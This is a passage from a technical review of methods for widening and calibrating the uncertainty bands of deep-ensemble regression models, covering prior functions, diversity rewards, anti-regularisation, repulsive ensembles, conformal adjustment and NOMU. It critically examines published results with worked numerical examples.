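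The first test used 20 slightly noisy points from the curve x sin x, in two clusters. Each ensemble had 20 members, each with two hidden layers of 512 units. The activation function was the error function, which levels off like tanh and allows both kernels to be calculated exactly. Only the ensemble with the added function matched the width of the exact posterior for Θ. The ordinary ensemble's band was narrower, and away from the clusters it was too narrow to contain the true curve. In smaller ensembles the width still matched well, but the average prediction got worse, because averaging fewer members leaves more of their random functions in the result.

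This test shows that the construction works as designed at a practical network size. It is weaker evidence that the posterior for Θ is the right target, because it uses only one curve.

The second test is closer to ordinary use and uses flight delay records from 2008, in date order. He and colleagues trained ensembles of five ReLU networks on the first 700,000 rows, repeating the training ten times. They tested the ensembles on five blocks of 100,000 rows, the first immediately after the training data and the others starting at rows 2, 3, 4 and 5 million. On the block with little or no shift, the new method had a slightly worse likelihood score than the standard ensemble, but its score deteriorated less as the shift increased. The methods did better on the block at 4 million than on the one at 3 million, perhaps because of the season, so the blocks did not become steadily harder.

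The slight loss is expected, since the new method's band was wider where the standard band was already adequate. The gain on later blocks is harder to explain, because the new method also used noisy copies of the outputs and a different penalty on the weights, and each score combined the model uncertainty with a learned noise output. An average over 100,000 flights also can't show whether the widths in two equally unfamiliar regions were similar.

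### Widening each member after training

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, leave training unchanged and widen the band afterwards. They interpret an ordinary ensemble as a very rough posterior that puts all its probability on the M trained sets of weights. Their extension replaces each of these sets with a Gaussian distribution around it. They let only the final-layer weights for the mean vary, all with the same variance γₘ, which a formula gives from the training data. The squared spread at x then increases by

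(1/M) Σₘ γₘ‖hₘ(x)‖²,

where ‖hₘ(x)‖² is the sum of the squared outputs of member m's last hidden layer. The average prediction stays the same.

In one simulation, Hoffmann and Elster trained ten networks on 200 noisy points from a function of one input. The ordinary ensemble's 95% intervals contained the true function at fewer than 60% of the test inputs. The extended intervals contained it everywhere, which Hoffmann and Elster call somewhat conservative. In a second simulation, with two inputs, the extended intervals contained the function at more than 80% of test inputs in almost every setting. Even with a single network, whose ordinary spread is zero, they contained it at about 70%.

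The test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, however, and the method may be unreliable in a gap. In theory, γₘ → 0 as the amount of training data grows, so the extra width shrinks everywhere, even where no new data arrive. In the earlier example of a line, with one measurement at x = 0, the best single variance for both a and b is 1/3, which gives a spread of 0.58 at x = 0 and 1.83 at x = 3. The exact spreads are 0.45 and 3.03. After 100 measurements, all at x = 0, the exact spread at x = 3 is still 3.0, but the extension gives 0.22. The extra measurements constrain only the intercept, but the single variance makes the slope look equally certain.

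Results on real data are consistent with this shrinkage. On a toxicity data set with 437 training rows, the extension raised the share of test outputs inside a five-member ensemble's model-uncertainty interval from 24.8% to 42.2%. On the song data, with 463,715 rows, the share rose only from 20.4% to 20.5%. These shares should be below 95% because the intervals leave out the noise in the outputs. The extension takes little extra computation and improves the intervals where data are scarce, but it doesn't reliably correct them where there are no data.

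### Which random functions to add

Most users of prior functions choose random ReLU networks, but recent work suggests that these can be a poor choice in gaps between training data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) drew random smooth curves over the range 0 to 10 and took 50 noisy training points from each of three narrow clusters. When they trained ten-member ensembles with resampling alone or with ReLU prior functions, the uncertainty band nearly closed between the clusters, even where the prediction was wrong.

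Over this range, random ReLU networks were almost straight lines. Two training points fix a straight line completely, so after training on three clusters very little of such a prior function remains in the gaps. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced it with a sum of random cosine waves:

p(x) = √(2/n) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢx + bᵢ),

with n = 1,024 waves. The shifts bᵢ are uniform between 0 and 2π, and the frequencies ωᵢ come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The sum approximates a Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), so the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the functions vary. With this prior, the band stayed open in the gaps and widened with distance from the data.

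They also tested the methods on eight standard data sets, removing the middle third of the data along one input to create a gap. The detection score in the table is the probability that a badly predicted point in the gap has a larger spread than a test point among the remaining data, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Detection, standard data | Correlation of spread and error, standard data | Correlation of spread and error, random curves |
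|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| ReLU prior functions | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine prior functions, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine prior functions, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

Cosine functions were clearly better at detecting the gap, but on real data the resampled ensemble was better at ranking predictions by their error. Part of the reason may be that Diaz-Bone and colleagues calculated the spread without using the measured outputs. Their band therefore reflects where the data lie but not where the curve is difficult. The strong results on random curves are unsurprising because those curves came from a Gaussian process with the same type of kernel. On real data, ℓ = 0.25 gave the best average detection of the settings they tried, but a user with no data in the gap couldn't have used detection results to choose it.

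### What the user still has to choose

These methods make the prior explicit, which is an improvement over a band that depends on a software library's default starting weights. The prior still influences the band's width in gaps between the data.

The most direct choice is the scale of the prior functions, β. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses 100 networks with prior functions, uses β to express how uncertain the user is, with larger values giving more uncertainty. In ordinary ensembles, the standard deviation of the starting weights plays a similar role, though few users think of it as a prior. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, studied linear models with more weights than noise-free training points. He proved that if the starting weights have standard deviation α and the correct prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's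 spread is α/τ times the posterior spread at every input. In this special case, the spread has the right shape but the wrong scale unless α equals τ.

In nonlinear models, the band's shape also depends on the kernel and on where the origin of the input space lies. In the earlier example of a wide ReLU network without biases, trained on one noise-free point at x = 1, the function that He and colleagues add makes the band 1.41 times as wide at every negative input, but the band still has zero width at every positive input. Cosine prior functions avoid this dependence on the origin because their kernel depends only on the distance between inputs.

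The trained part of each member also affects the width of the band. A sum of cosine waves has the same spread everywhere, but if a ReLU network is trained to cancel it, the network's straight tails still make the band widen without limit. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this by building the trainable correction from cosine waves too.

None of these choices removes the unevenness that comes from having few members, because an ensemble of five still contains only five random functions.

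## Training members to disagree away from the data

Prior functions and anchors give each member its own random component, which makes the members disagree. Other methods change the training objective to favour disagreement directly, or change the members' design so that they extrapolate differently. None of these methods needs measured outputs in the empty regions, but without such outputs the data can't determine how far apart the predictions there should be, so something else has to set the distance.

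### A push at one end of the range

Suppose that two members fit the eight points of the running example and that each can bend once more beyond the last point on either side:

f(x) = g(x) + r · max(0, x − 0.65) + l · max(0, −x − 0.65).

Both members share the curve g, which passes through all eight points, but each has its own r and l. Changing r moves the prediction at x = 1 but not at x = −1 or at the training points. At the start, the two members' predictions differ by 0.1 at each end.

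The objective can also include a reward equal to γ times the variance of the two predictions at x = 1. If the predictions differ by D, their variance is D²/4. A gradient step of size η then multiplies D by 1 + 0.35²ηγ, which is 1.1225 if ηγ = 1. After 20 such steps, the predictions differ by 1.01 at x = 1, but still by 0.1 at x = −1, which the algorithm never samples. The training error hasn't changed, but the band is now ten times as wide at x = 1 as at x = −1.

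The difference depends on the number of steps and the reward strength. It is 10.2 after 40 steps, and only 0.33 after 20 steps with half the reward strength. The reward also has no effect unless the members already disagree, because its gradient is zero when D = 0.

In a real network, most weights affect predictions at many inputs. A push at x = 1 changes the prediction at another input x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, 1), so it can change predictions at inputs the algorithm never samples. Which predictions change depends on the network's design and current weights.

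### Rewarding disagreement over the whole input space

The obvious remedy for the lopsided band is to sample inputs everywhere. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, train the members together to minimize

(average training loss of the members) − γ · (average squared spread over random inputs).

The random inputs come from a uniform distribution over a box that contains all possible inputs. Each training step draws as many random inputs as the current batch has training points. Jain and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call uncertainty collapse, in which a few members happen to agree far from the data.

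The inputs where members are trained to disagree are sampled uniformly because nobody knows where future inputs will lie. If there are N possible inputs, the uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1/N, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from any distribution of future inputs is at most ln N. Any other choice gives some input a probability below 1/N, and the divergence exceeds ln N if all future inputs equal that one. Uniform sampling therefore minimizes the worst-case divergence, but this doesn't show how far apart the members' predictions should be at the sampled inputs.

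The reward can grow without limit unless the outputs are bounded. Jain and colleagues scale the outputs to a fixed range, and in their first example a sigmoid keeps each predicted mean between 0 and 1. Four members then have the largest possible spread, 0.5, when two predict 0 and two predict 1. Where the data don't constrain the members, the reward pushes them towards this arrangement, so the band's width in a large gap partly depends on the output range.

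That example used a noisy curve with training points in two regions. An ordinary ensemble of four small ReLU networks had almost no spread in part of the empty region on the left, and an ensemble of 120 had almost none there either. With γ = 3, the four-network ensemble's band widened there and in the gap between the training regions, and stayed reasonably narrow near the data. With γ = 10, the band was too wide everywhere.

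The table shows negative log-likelihoods from larger tests, again with four networks (lower is better).

| Data and held-out cases | Held-out, ordinary | Held-out, with reward | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein–DNA binding, strongest 10% | 0.749 | 0.715 | −0.427 | −0.431 |
| Protein–DNA binding, sequences over 80% G or C | −0.694 | −0.701 | −0.565 | −0.573 |
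| Men's ages from photographs, oldest 10% | 1.310 | 1.129 | −0.219 | −0.231 |
| Boston housing, highest 5% of prices | 1.591 | 0.568 | −0.901 | −0.953 |
| Power plant, highest 5% of outputs | −1.734 | −1.638 | −1.521 | −1.523 |

The binding scores are averages over 38 proteins, with 300 training sequences for each. The last two rows are from a group of nine standard data sets, and the reward improved the held-out score on six of the nine.

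However, most of these tests held out cases by their outputs. An expensive house can have features much like those of cheaper ones, so its input may not lie in a region without training data, and networks that have never seen a high price will tend to predict too low. Only the test in the second row held out a region of the input space, and it showed the smallest improvement in the table. Training on adversarial examples, the optional step in the original deep ensemble recipe, did equally well on that test, with a score of −0.701.

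The results for choosing measurements are more encouraging. Jain and colleagues used the ensembles to search for the DNA sequence that binds most strongly to each of the 38 proteins, starting from 200 measured sequences and adding 10 in each of 30 rounds. Averaged over 20 runs, the ensemble with the reward ended closer to the best sequence than the ordinary ensemble did for 26 of the proteins. When they evaluated the reward only at the training inputs, this number fell to 21, hardly better than chance.

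Two variants change where the reward acts. One gives more weight to sampled inputs far from the current batch of training points. The other moves each sampled input one step in the direction that most reduces the spread, so training concentrates where the members agree too much. This extra step can double the computing time.

### Large weights under a loss limit

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, avoid sampled inputs altogether. They object that artificial inputs may not resemble the unfamiliar ones that the ensemble later meets. Their method reverses the usual penalty on large weights. Each member trains separately to minimize

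L(θ) − λ · (1/d) Σₖ ln(θₖ²),

where L is the training loss and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights. After every batch, the algorithm sets λ to 1 if the loss is at or below a threshold τ, and to 0 if it is above. The weights therefore grow until the fit becomes too poor, then training repairs the fit, and the cycle repeats.

The idea is that weights can grow most easily where they hardly affect the training loss. A hidden unit that is almost inactive on the training data can have a large outgoing weight without raising that loss much. If an unfamiliar input activates that unit strongly, the members' predictions for that input will differ a lot.

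For a linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues calculate the result under simplifying assumptions. In an example with two inputs, the mean squares over the training data are 1 and 0.01, the true weights are zero, and the allowed extra squared error is 0.02. The method divides this allowance equally, so the two weights have variances of 0.01/1 = 0.01 and 0.01/0.01 = 1. The spread is therefore 0.1 at the point (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), a direction in which the data hardly vary. This pattern is sensible, but the scale depends on the allowance, and allowing four times as much error would double the spread everywhere.

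The explanation works better for extrapolation than for gaps. A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer can't be nearly inactive on both sides of a gap and strongly active inside it, because its output between two training points can't exceed the larger of its outputs at those points. Deeper layers don't have this restriction, and on the noisy curve that Jain and colleagues used, an ensemble of 20 anti-regularised networks became more uncertain in the empty regions.

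The main regression test was counting vehicles in traffic camera images. The inputs were features from a pretrained image network, and each ensemble had five members. The table gives negative log-likelihoods averaged over five runs.

| Method | Unfamiliar cameras | Large bus in view | Rain on the lens | Familiar cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| Anchors | 6.03 | 3.86 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
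| Diversity reward | 6.24 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 1.06 |
| Anti-regularised ensemble | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 | 1.18 |

Anti-regularisation helped considerably with unfamiliar cameras and large buses, but with rain it improved only the calibration error. The diversity reward did no better than ordinary training on any of the three.

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers chose the settings. For the diversity reward and the anchors, they picked the settings that did best on familiar held-out images, which favours weak disagreement. For their own method, they set τ at 1.25 times the ordinary ensemble's held-out loss, which allowed wider bands with somewhat worse performance on familiar images. A fairer comparison would allow the same held-out loss for every method.

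The rule for τ also works only if the loss is positive. A negative log-likelihood can fall below zero, as it did in most of Jain and colleagues' tests on familiar data. Multiplying a loss of −1 by 1.25 gives −1.25, a stricter threshold than the ordinary ensemble can meet.

### Penalising similar functions

A repulsive ensemble adds a penalty when members are too similar. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, use one in particle physics and give the loss for member i as

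−(1/B) Σ_b ln p(y_b | x_b, θᵢ) + (β/N) · Σⱼ K(fᵢ, f̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ K(f̂ᵢ, f̂ⱼ) + |θᵢ|²/(2Nσ_prior²).

The first term is the likelihood loss over a batch of B training points, and the last is a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The middle term is the repulsion. Its kernel K is largest when two members make the same predictions and falls towards zero as their predictions move apart. A hat marks a quantity that the algorithm treats as a constant when it computes gradients, so the numerator pushes member i away from the others and the denominator only scales the push. N is the number of training points, and β sets the strength of the repulsion.

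Unlike the diversity reward, this push fades when the members' predictions are far apart. With two members, a Gaussian kernel and one input, it falls to less than a tenth of its maximum once the predictions are three kernel widths apart. The kernel width therefore helps determine how much the members disagree after training.

Haußmann and colleagues explain that β = 1 is correct in an idealized derivation where the members become samples from a posterior, but in practice users can tune it. Haußmann and colleagues also evaluate the kernel on small batches of training data. In the running example, the penalty would therefore compare the members only at the eight training points, where they should all agree. If the members fit those points exactly, they don't differ there, and the penalty doesn't push them apart. Any extra disagreement in the gap would have to come indirectly from pushes earlier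 in training.

Bahl and colleagues trained networks to predict a squared amplitude, a quantity that determines how often a particle collision has a particular outcome. They varied β from 0 to 10 and the training set size from about 1% to 80% of 1.1 million simulated collisions. β visibly affected the uncertainty estimates only when the training set had fewer than about 110,000 collisions, as one would expect from a term divided by N.

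Bahl and colleagues then removed all collisions within 40 units of a chosen energy from the training data, which left a wide gap. The repulsive ensemble's spread rose inside the gap and returned to its usual level outside, as it should. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty also rose there, but it stayed higher across the whole range. They didn't report the same test for an ordinary ensemble (β = 0), which might have done just as well, since β hardly mattered with large training sets.

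The gap was also easy to predict because the amplitude barely changed across it. The predictions therefore stayed accurate, and the total band was considerably wider than the errors. Haußmann and colleagues' one-dimensional comparison, described earlier, also used a repulsive ensemble, which didn't keep its stated coverage outside the training range.

Some repulsive ensembles compare weights instead of predictions, including, by de Mathelin and colleagues' description, the one in their traffic test. But networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021) therefore compare functions in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, a paper on classification. They point out that calculating the distance between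 two deep networks exactly is computationally intractable in general, so one has to estimate it from sampled inputs, and must again choose which inputs to sample.

### A different activation function for each member

In *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions*, Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol (2023) make the five ensemble members differ by giving each its own activation function from a set of seven, including tanh, Swish and a linear function. This requires no sampled inputs or repulsion strength. Training otherwise follows the anchored method, so comparing the two ensembles shows the effect of varying the activation functions.

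The varied ensemble had a better likelihood score than the anchored one on 23 of 25 data sets, of which 20 were artificial and 5 real. Its typical error was lower on 14 and higher on 8. In the artificial tests, the test inputs covered a wider range than the training inputs. The table shows some of the largest effects, and lower values are better throughout.

| Data set | Likelihood score, anchored | Likelihood score, varied functions | Typical error, anchored | Typical error, varied functions |
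|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x, two clusters | 38.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Forrester, 1 input | 50.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Ackley, 7 inputs | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Griewank, 4 inputs | 4.6 | 4.8 | 42 | 79 |
| Wing weight, 10 inputs | 5.5 | 5.4 | 63 | over 100 |

On the Griewank and wing weight functions, the errors grew a lot but the likelihood score hardly changed, because the wider band made up for the less accurate average prediction.

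Stoyanova and colleagues argue that users should choose activation functions for variety rather than suitability to the task, because an ensemble can benefit from weaker members. This is reasonable for the ensemble's average if the members' errors cancel, but it can make the band too wide near the data. With one input, a network with linear activations can compute only a straight line. If four members fit a training point exactly and a linear one misses it by 0.5, the spread at that point is 0.22, when on noise-free data it should be zero.

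Each member's tail depends on its activation function, so the choice of activation functions also affects the width and shape of the band beyond the data. Stoyanova and colleagues praise their ensemble for having the widest band of all the methods on the x sin x curve. A wide band was better there because the others were much too narrow, but width alone can't show that the band was right.

### When a regular band is still arbitrary

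All of these methods can turn an irregular band into one that widens smoothly away from the data, but the smoothness may come from the settings. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out data, but those data come from the same regions as the training points. The rule therefore gives the widest band that doesn't worsen predictions in those regions, which may be much wider than the errors in the gap. The threshold τ has the same limitation, since it depends only on the loss at points with known outputs.

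The form of the reward also matters. The variance that Jain and colleagues maximize is proportional to the average squared difference between pairs of members. Tiulpin and Blaschko use a distribution with several peaks to show that maximizing this kind of reward can represent a posterior poorly. The squared difference keeps growing as members separate, so it favours extreme positions over likely ones. Tiulpin and Blaschko's own term also grows with distance, but they train the members one after another, and the term depends mainly on the new member's distance from the most similar earlier one. A new member therefore adds almost nothing to the term if it matches an earlier one, however far it is from the others.

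With many input variables, uniform sampling also misses most of the space. Dividing each of ten input ranges into ten parts gives 10 billion cells, and a million sampled points can reach at most one in 10,000 of them. If the data occupy the middle half of each range, only one sampled point in 1,024 falls within the range of the data, so the members get almost no direct training to disagree in a gap inside the data.

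This may explain some of the differences between the results. The binding data has only about 32,000 distinct DNA sequences, and 100,000 random draws would visit about 96% of them. The traffic test has far too many possible feature combinations for random draws to cover, and the reward didn't help there. The reward improved the score on the photographs, which is puzzling because uniformly random pixels look like static, not older men. Rewarding disagreement on those random images presumably increased it on the faces too, through shared weights, but this isn't guaranteed to happen with another network.

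A simple check is to retrain with the reward, the repulsion or the permitted loss halved and then doubled. If the error on held-out data stays the same while the width in the gap changes a lot, the setting is determining the width. Holding out a whole region, as described earlier, can help choose between the settings, but only if the curve behaves similarly in the actual gap.

### The cost in accuracy

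Too much forced disagreement harms the fit because the objective trades accuracy for diversity. Suppose two members predict y + D/2 and y − D/2 at a training point with output y. Their average squared error is D²/4, and the diversity reward at the same input is γD²/4. If the algorithm samples that input for the diversity reward as often as it trains on it, disagreement improves the objective once γ exceeds 1. With the likelihood loss and a fixed noise variance σ², the threshold is 1/(2σ²), so the reward must be weaker when the data are noisier.

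This suggests that harm should appear fairly suddenly as γ grows, and Jain and colleagues found roughly that. Across the standard and protein data sets, increasing γ had little effect on the score for familiar data up to a point, then worsened it fairly consistently. The average prediction can stay accurate at a larger γ than the band can. In the example above, the average is still exactly y. On their noisy curve, γ = 10 made the band too wide near the data, but the average stayed accurate.

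They reply that, with γ chosen carefully, adding the reward "should not make your model worse", and the familiar-data scores in the first table support this. But on the naval propulsion data, their distance-weighted variant worsened the likelihood score from −2.74 to −2.30 on familiar cases and from −2.58 to −2.13 on held-out ones, while the unweighted reward improved both. Selecting γ on held-out data therefore doesn't prevent harm in every version of the method.

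De Mathelin and colleagues openly accept worse performance on familiar data. They argue that tuning on held-out data takes time and often leaves too little diversity, so they fix the permitted loss in advance. On familiar traffic images, their likelihood score was 15% worse than the ordinary ensemble's in the camera test and 19% worse in the bus test. The loss threshold is essential to keeping the decline this small, because the training loss exploded when they left the weight reward on throughout. For image classification, they had to replace the usual output layer and loss to make the method work. Its accuracy on pictures of clothing was 87.2%, compared with 88.6% for an ensemble trained on the same loss.

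Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how often the ensemble receives unfamiliar inputs. In the camera test, the anti-regularised ensemble lost 0.15 on each familiar image and gained 2.40 on each unfamiliar one, so it did better overall if more than about 6% of the images were from new cameras. In the rain test, it did worse on both kinds of image.

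## Rescaling the band or learning its width separately

Most of the corrections so far require retraining the ensemble. Rescaling takes less compute because it leaves the trained networks unchanged and only requires choosing a calibration factor on held-out data.

### One factor for the whole band

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* calculates the factor as

c = √[(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ²/sᵢ²],

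where eᵢ is the error at held-out point i and sᵢ is the spread there. This is also the factor that gives the best Gaussian likelihood on those points. The study's five-member ensembles for airflow around cars needed factors between 2.61 and 3.44, one for each of four predicted quantities. On other cars of the body style used in training, rescaling raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 68% to 95%.

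If the half-width is 1 at the left end of the range and 3 at the right end, and the correct half-width is 2 at both, a factor of 2 gives half-widths of 2 and 6. This corrects the left end but leaves the right end three times too wide. A factor of ⅔ corrects the right end but leaves the left end three times too narrow. The ratio between the half-widths stays at 3 whatever the factor, so the formula produces a compromise that is wrong at both ends. With spreads of 0.5 and 1.5 and a typical error of 1 at each end, c is 1.49 and the rescaled spreads are 0.75 and 2.24.

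The same limitation applies when the errors grow faster than the band. On estate cars, which the networks had not seen, the typical pressure error was 35% larger than on familiar cars, but the ensemble's spread was only 11% larger. Multiplying both spreads by the same factor leaves that 11% unchanged. Even so, coverage over all four quantities stayed at 94.7%, so a single factor can be good enough for a modest shift.

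Rescaling the bands on familiar angles did not make them wide enough for aircraft wings at angles up to about 2.5 degrees outside the training range. The study tested only dropout and a Gaussian process there. The typical error at the new angles should have equaled the predicted standard deviation, but it was 2.0 times as large for dropout and 4.7 times as large for the Gaussian process.

### Separate factors for noise and disagreement

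A band that combines data noise with the spread may need a different correction for each part. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, therefore use the half-width

γ₁a(x) + γ₂e(x),

where a(x) is the estimated width due to noise and e(x) is the estimated width due to model uncertainty. They try over 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁. For each one, they set γ₁ so that the band reaches its stated coverage on held-out data. They then keep the ratio with the best quantile loss, a score that penalizes both wide intervals and missed values.

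One test combined e(x) from deep ensembles with a(x) from a network trained to predict quantiles. Across 17 data sets, the combined 95% intervals were on average 28.6% narrower than those from the ensembles alone, at almost the same coverage. The best ratio also changed sensibly with the data. For predicting house prices, it was 0.64 with two features, 14.5 with all the features, and 100 with all the features but only a fifth of the training data. Since 100 was the largest value tried, the best ratio in that last case may have been higher still.

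Scaling the noise width and the spread by separate factors can make a lopsided band more even, but only by giving the spread less relative weight everywhere, including in gaps where it may already be too small. If the noise width is 1 at both ends and the spreads are 1 and 3, equal factors give half-widths in the ratio 2 to 4. Halving γ₂, the factor on the spread, changes the ratio to 1.5 to 2.5. On a noise-free curve, a(x) should be zero, so only γ₂ affects the band.

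### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment chooses the factor in a way that guarantees a stated average coverage, whatever the networks or the distribution of the errors. For a deep ensemble, one version has four steps:

1. Set aside m calibration points and train the ensemble on the rest.
2. At each calibration point, divide the size of the prediction error by the spread. The result is that point's score.
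3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. At every new input, draw the band q spreads either side of the average prediction.

With 99 calibration points and a stated coverage of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new point is like the calibration points, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among their scores, so it is at or below q with a probability of at least 90%.

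The running example has too few points for this. For 90% coverage, the method needs at least nine calibration points in addition to the training data, because with eight the required position is the ninth, which doesn't exist. Small calibration sets also make the coverage unpredictable, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. The coverage a particular user gets has a standard deviation around 90% of 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration points, and 0.9 percentage points with 999. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) demonstrates this in simulations and concludes that, for small sets, the guarantee is a poor indicator of the coverage a user will get.

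This version still multiplies the whole band by one number. Another version adds the same amount to the half-width everywhere. For example, adding 1 to half-widths of 1 and 3 gives 2 and 4. This reduces the ratio between them from 3 to 2, but the added amount doesn't depend on conditions at either end.

The guarantee also requires the calibration and test points to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. This condition fails in an extrapolation region, where every test point lies beyond all the calibration points. If the error keeps growing there while the spread levels off, a new score can be 6 when every calibration score was below 2. Haußmann and colleagues point out that conformal intervals get their shape from the underlying model and don't control how it extrapolates.

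Even for exchangeable points, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Azizi and colleagues cite proofs that any method must give infinitely wide intervals if it guarantees 90% coverage at every input from finite data, without assumptions about the distribution.

### Local adjustments and adjustments for shift

Recent methods let the adjustment vary with the input. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, divide the calibration points into two groups. They use the first to fit a Bayesian model of how large the errors are at each input, and the second to calibrate that model. Where points are missing, the model's predictions become more uncertain and the band widens. In an example with almost no training data between x = 7 and x = 8, ordinary conformal intervals stayed narrow there, while the new ones widened. How much they widen depends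 on the Bayesian model, so the user must again choose a prior.

In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) start from a Bayesian network that supplies many plausible lower and upper limits at each input. They discard the most extreme limits, but fewer of them where the nearest training points are far away. They then add the same conformal correction everywhere. To test whether the intervals responded to scarce data, they divided the average interval length for unusual test points by the average for typical ones. On concrete data, this ratio was 1.15 for CREDO and 0.83 for a standard conformal method, which gave unusual mixtures narrower intervals than typical ones. On house prices, the ratios were 1.64 for CREDO and 1.36 for the standard method. On superconductors, the standard method had the higher ratio, at 1.14 compared with 1.09.

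The extra width can't exceed the range of limits that the network supplies. If those limits are nearly the same in a gap in the data, keeping all of them widens the band very little. The usual guarantee holds for both methods only when the points are exchangeable, and the 2025 paper leaves shifted data to future work.

To calibrate a band for extrapolation, one can use points outside the training range. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits formulas for the performance of language models, recommends a calibration set that lies along the direction of extrapolation. For a regression band, this means training on a shorter range, measuring the errors just beyond it, and using them to set the band's width beyond the full range. The method assumes that the next stretch of the curve will be about as hard to predict as the held-out stretch.

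In *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data*, Chen and Ferson (2026) make the adjustment depend on the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. They fit lower and upper curves to calibration points for the mismatch between prediction and observation at each distance. They use the midpoint of the two curves inside the training range and the upper curve beyond it. With 40 noisy points from y = x³ between −4 and 4, the band still enclosed the observations out to ±8.

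They also tested the method on standard data sets, holding out the points farthest from the centre. The starting model was an ensemble of networks with weights sampled from an approximate posterior. The table gives results for the held-out points. The width is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on the predicted distribution, divided by the range of the middle 90% of the outputs.

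| Data set | Coverage, original ensemble | Coverage, adjusted | Relative width, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 89% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Boston housing | 94% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 99% | 100% | 13 |
| Power plant | 100% | 100% | 75 |
| Naval propulsion | 100% | 100% | 242 |

The yacht result is a real improvement at a tolerable width. On the concrete data, though, the method gained one percentage point of coverage with bounds 13 times as wide as the range containing nearly all the outputs, so an engineer could learn nothing about the concrete from them. The method is also poorly suited to gaps in the data. In the running example, the Mahalanobis distance is zero at the centre of the gap, so the input there gets the adjustment meant for inputs with the most data around them.

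### Learning the width with a second network

NOMU (neural optimization-based model uncertainty) learns the width instead of computing it from disagreement. Heiss and colleagues train two connected sub-networks, one that outputs the prediction f(x) and one that outputs a raw width r(x). The width network also receives the values in the prediction network's last hidden layer, so it can use the features that matter for the prediction. The connection is one-way, so training the width doesn't change the prediction. A user who has the original training points can therefore add a width network to an already trained prediction network.

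Training minimizes

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + A Σᵢ r(xᵢ)² + B · (average of exp(−C r(x)) over random inputs x),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term fits the data. The second keeps the raw width close to zero at the training points. The third is smallest when the raw width is large, so it pushes the width up at inputs drawn at random from the whole input region. The published settings for the one-dimensional curves are A = 0.1, B = 0.01 and C = 30.

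The upward push at a random input is proportional to BC exp(−Cr). It is 0.3 at a raw width of zero, 0.015 at 0.1 and 0.0007 at 0.2, so it shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Close to a training point, the second term keeps the width small, and the penalty on large weights limits how steeply it can rise on either side. The width can rise more farther away, so the band narrows at the data and widens between them.

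After training, a read-out map converts the raw width into a standard deviation:

σ(x) = L(1 − exp(−(max(0, r(x)) + l)/L)),

where L is the maximum and l is a small minimum for numerical stability. With the published values L = 2 and l = 0.001, the map gives the following results.

| Raw width r(x) | Standard deviation σ(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.26 |
| Very large | 2 |

The half-width is σ(x) times a calibration factor, as with the other methods.

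### What NOMU guarantees and what the user sets

Heiss and colleagues prove that NOMU meets three of their five requirements: non-negativity, zero width at the data, and vanishing. They offer an argument, but not a proof, that the band widens with distance from the data, which is the requirement that deep ensembles most visibly fail. The argument is plausible for the running example because the second and third terms of the loss don't contain the measured outputs and treat the left and right sides alike. The band could still be lopsided because of the features that the prediction network learned or the width network's random start, so retraining with new seeds remains a useful check.

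The user largely determines the size of the band. The maximum L plays the same role as the prior standard deviation of a Gaussian process. In the published tests the outputs ran from −1 to 1, so a maximum of 2 equals their full range. Because the upward push fades early, the raw width may never approach L, in which case B, C, the weight penalty and the length of training determine the width.

The learned width also depends on the region from which the random inputs are drawn. If they come from −1 to 1, 35% of them fall in the gap of the running example. Extending the region to −3 to 3 lowers this to 12%, which makes the push to widen the band in the gap a third as strong. Beyond the chosen region, nothing trains the width to grow. With many input variables, uniform sampling misses most of the space, as it did for the diversity reward, so Heiss and colleagues suggest drawing the random inputs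 from a large collection of unlabelled examples instead.

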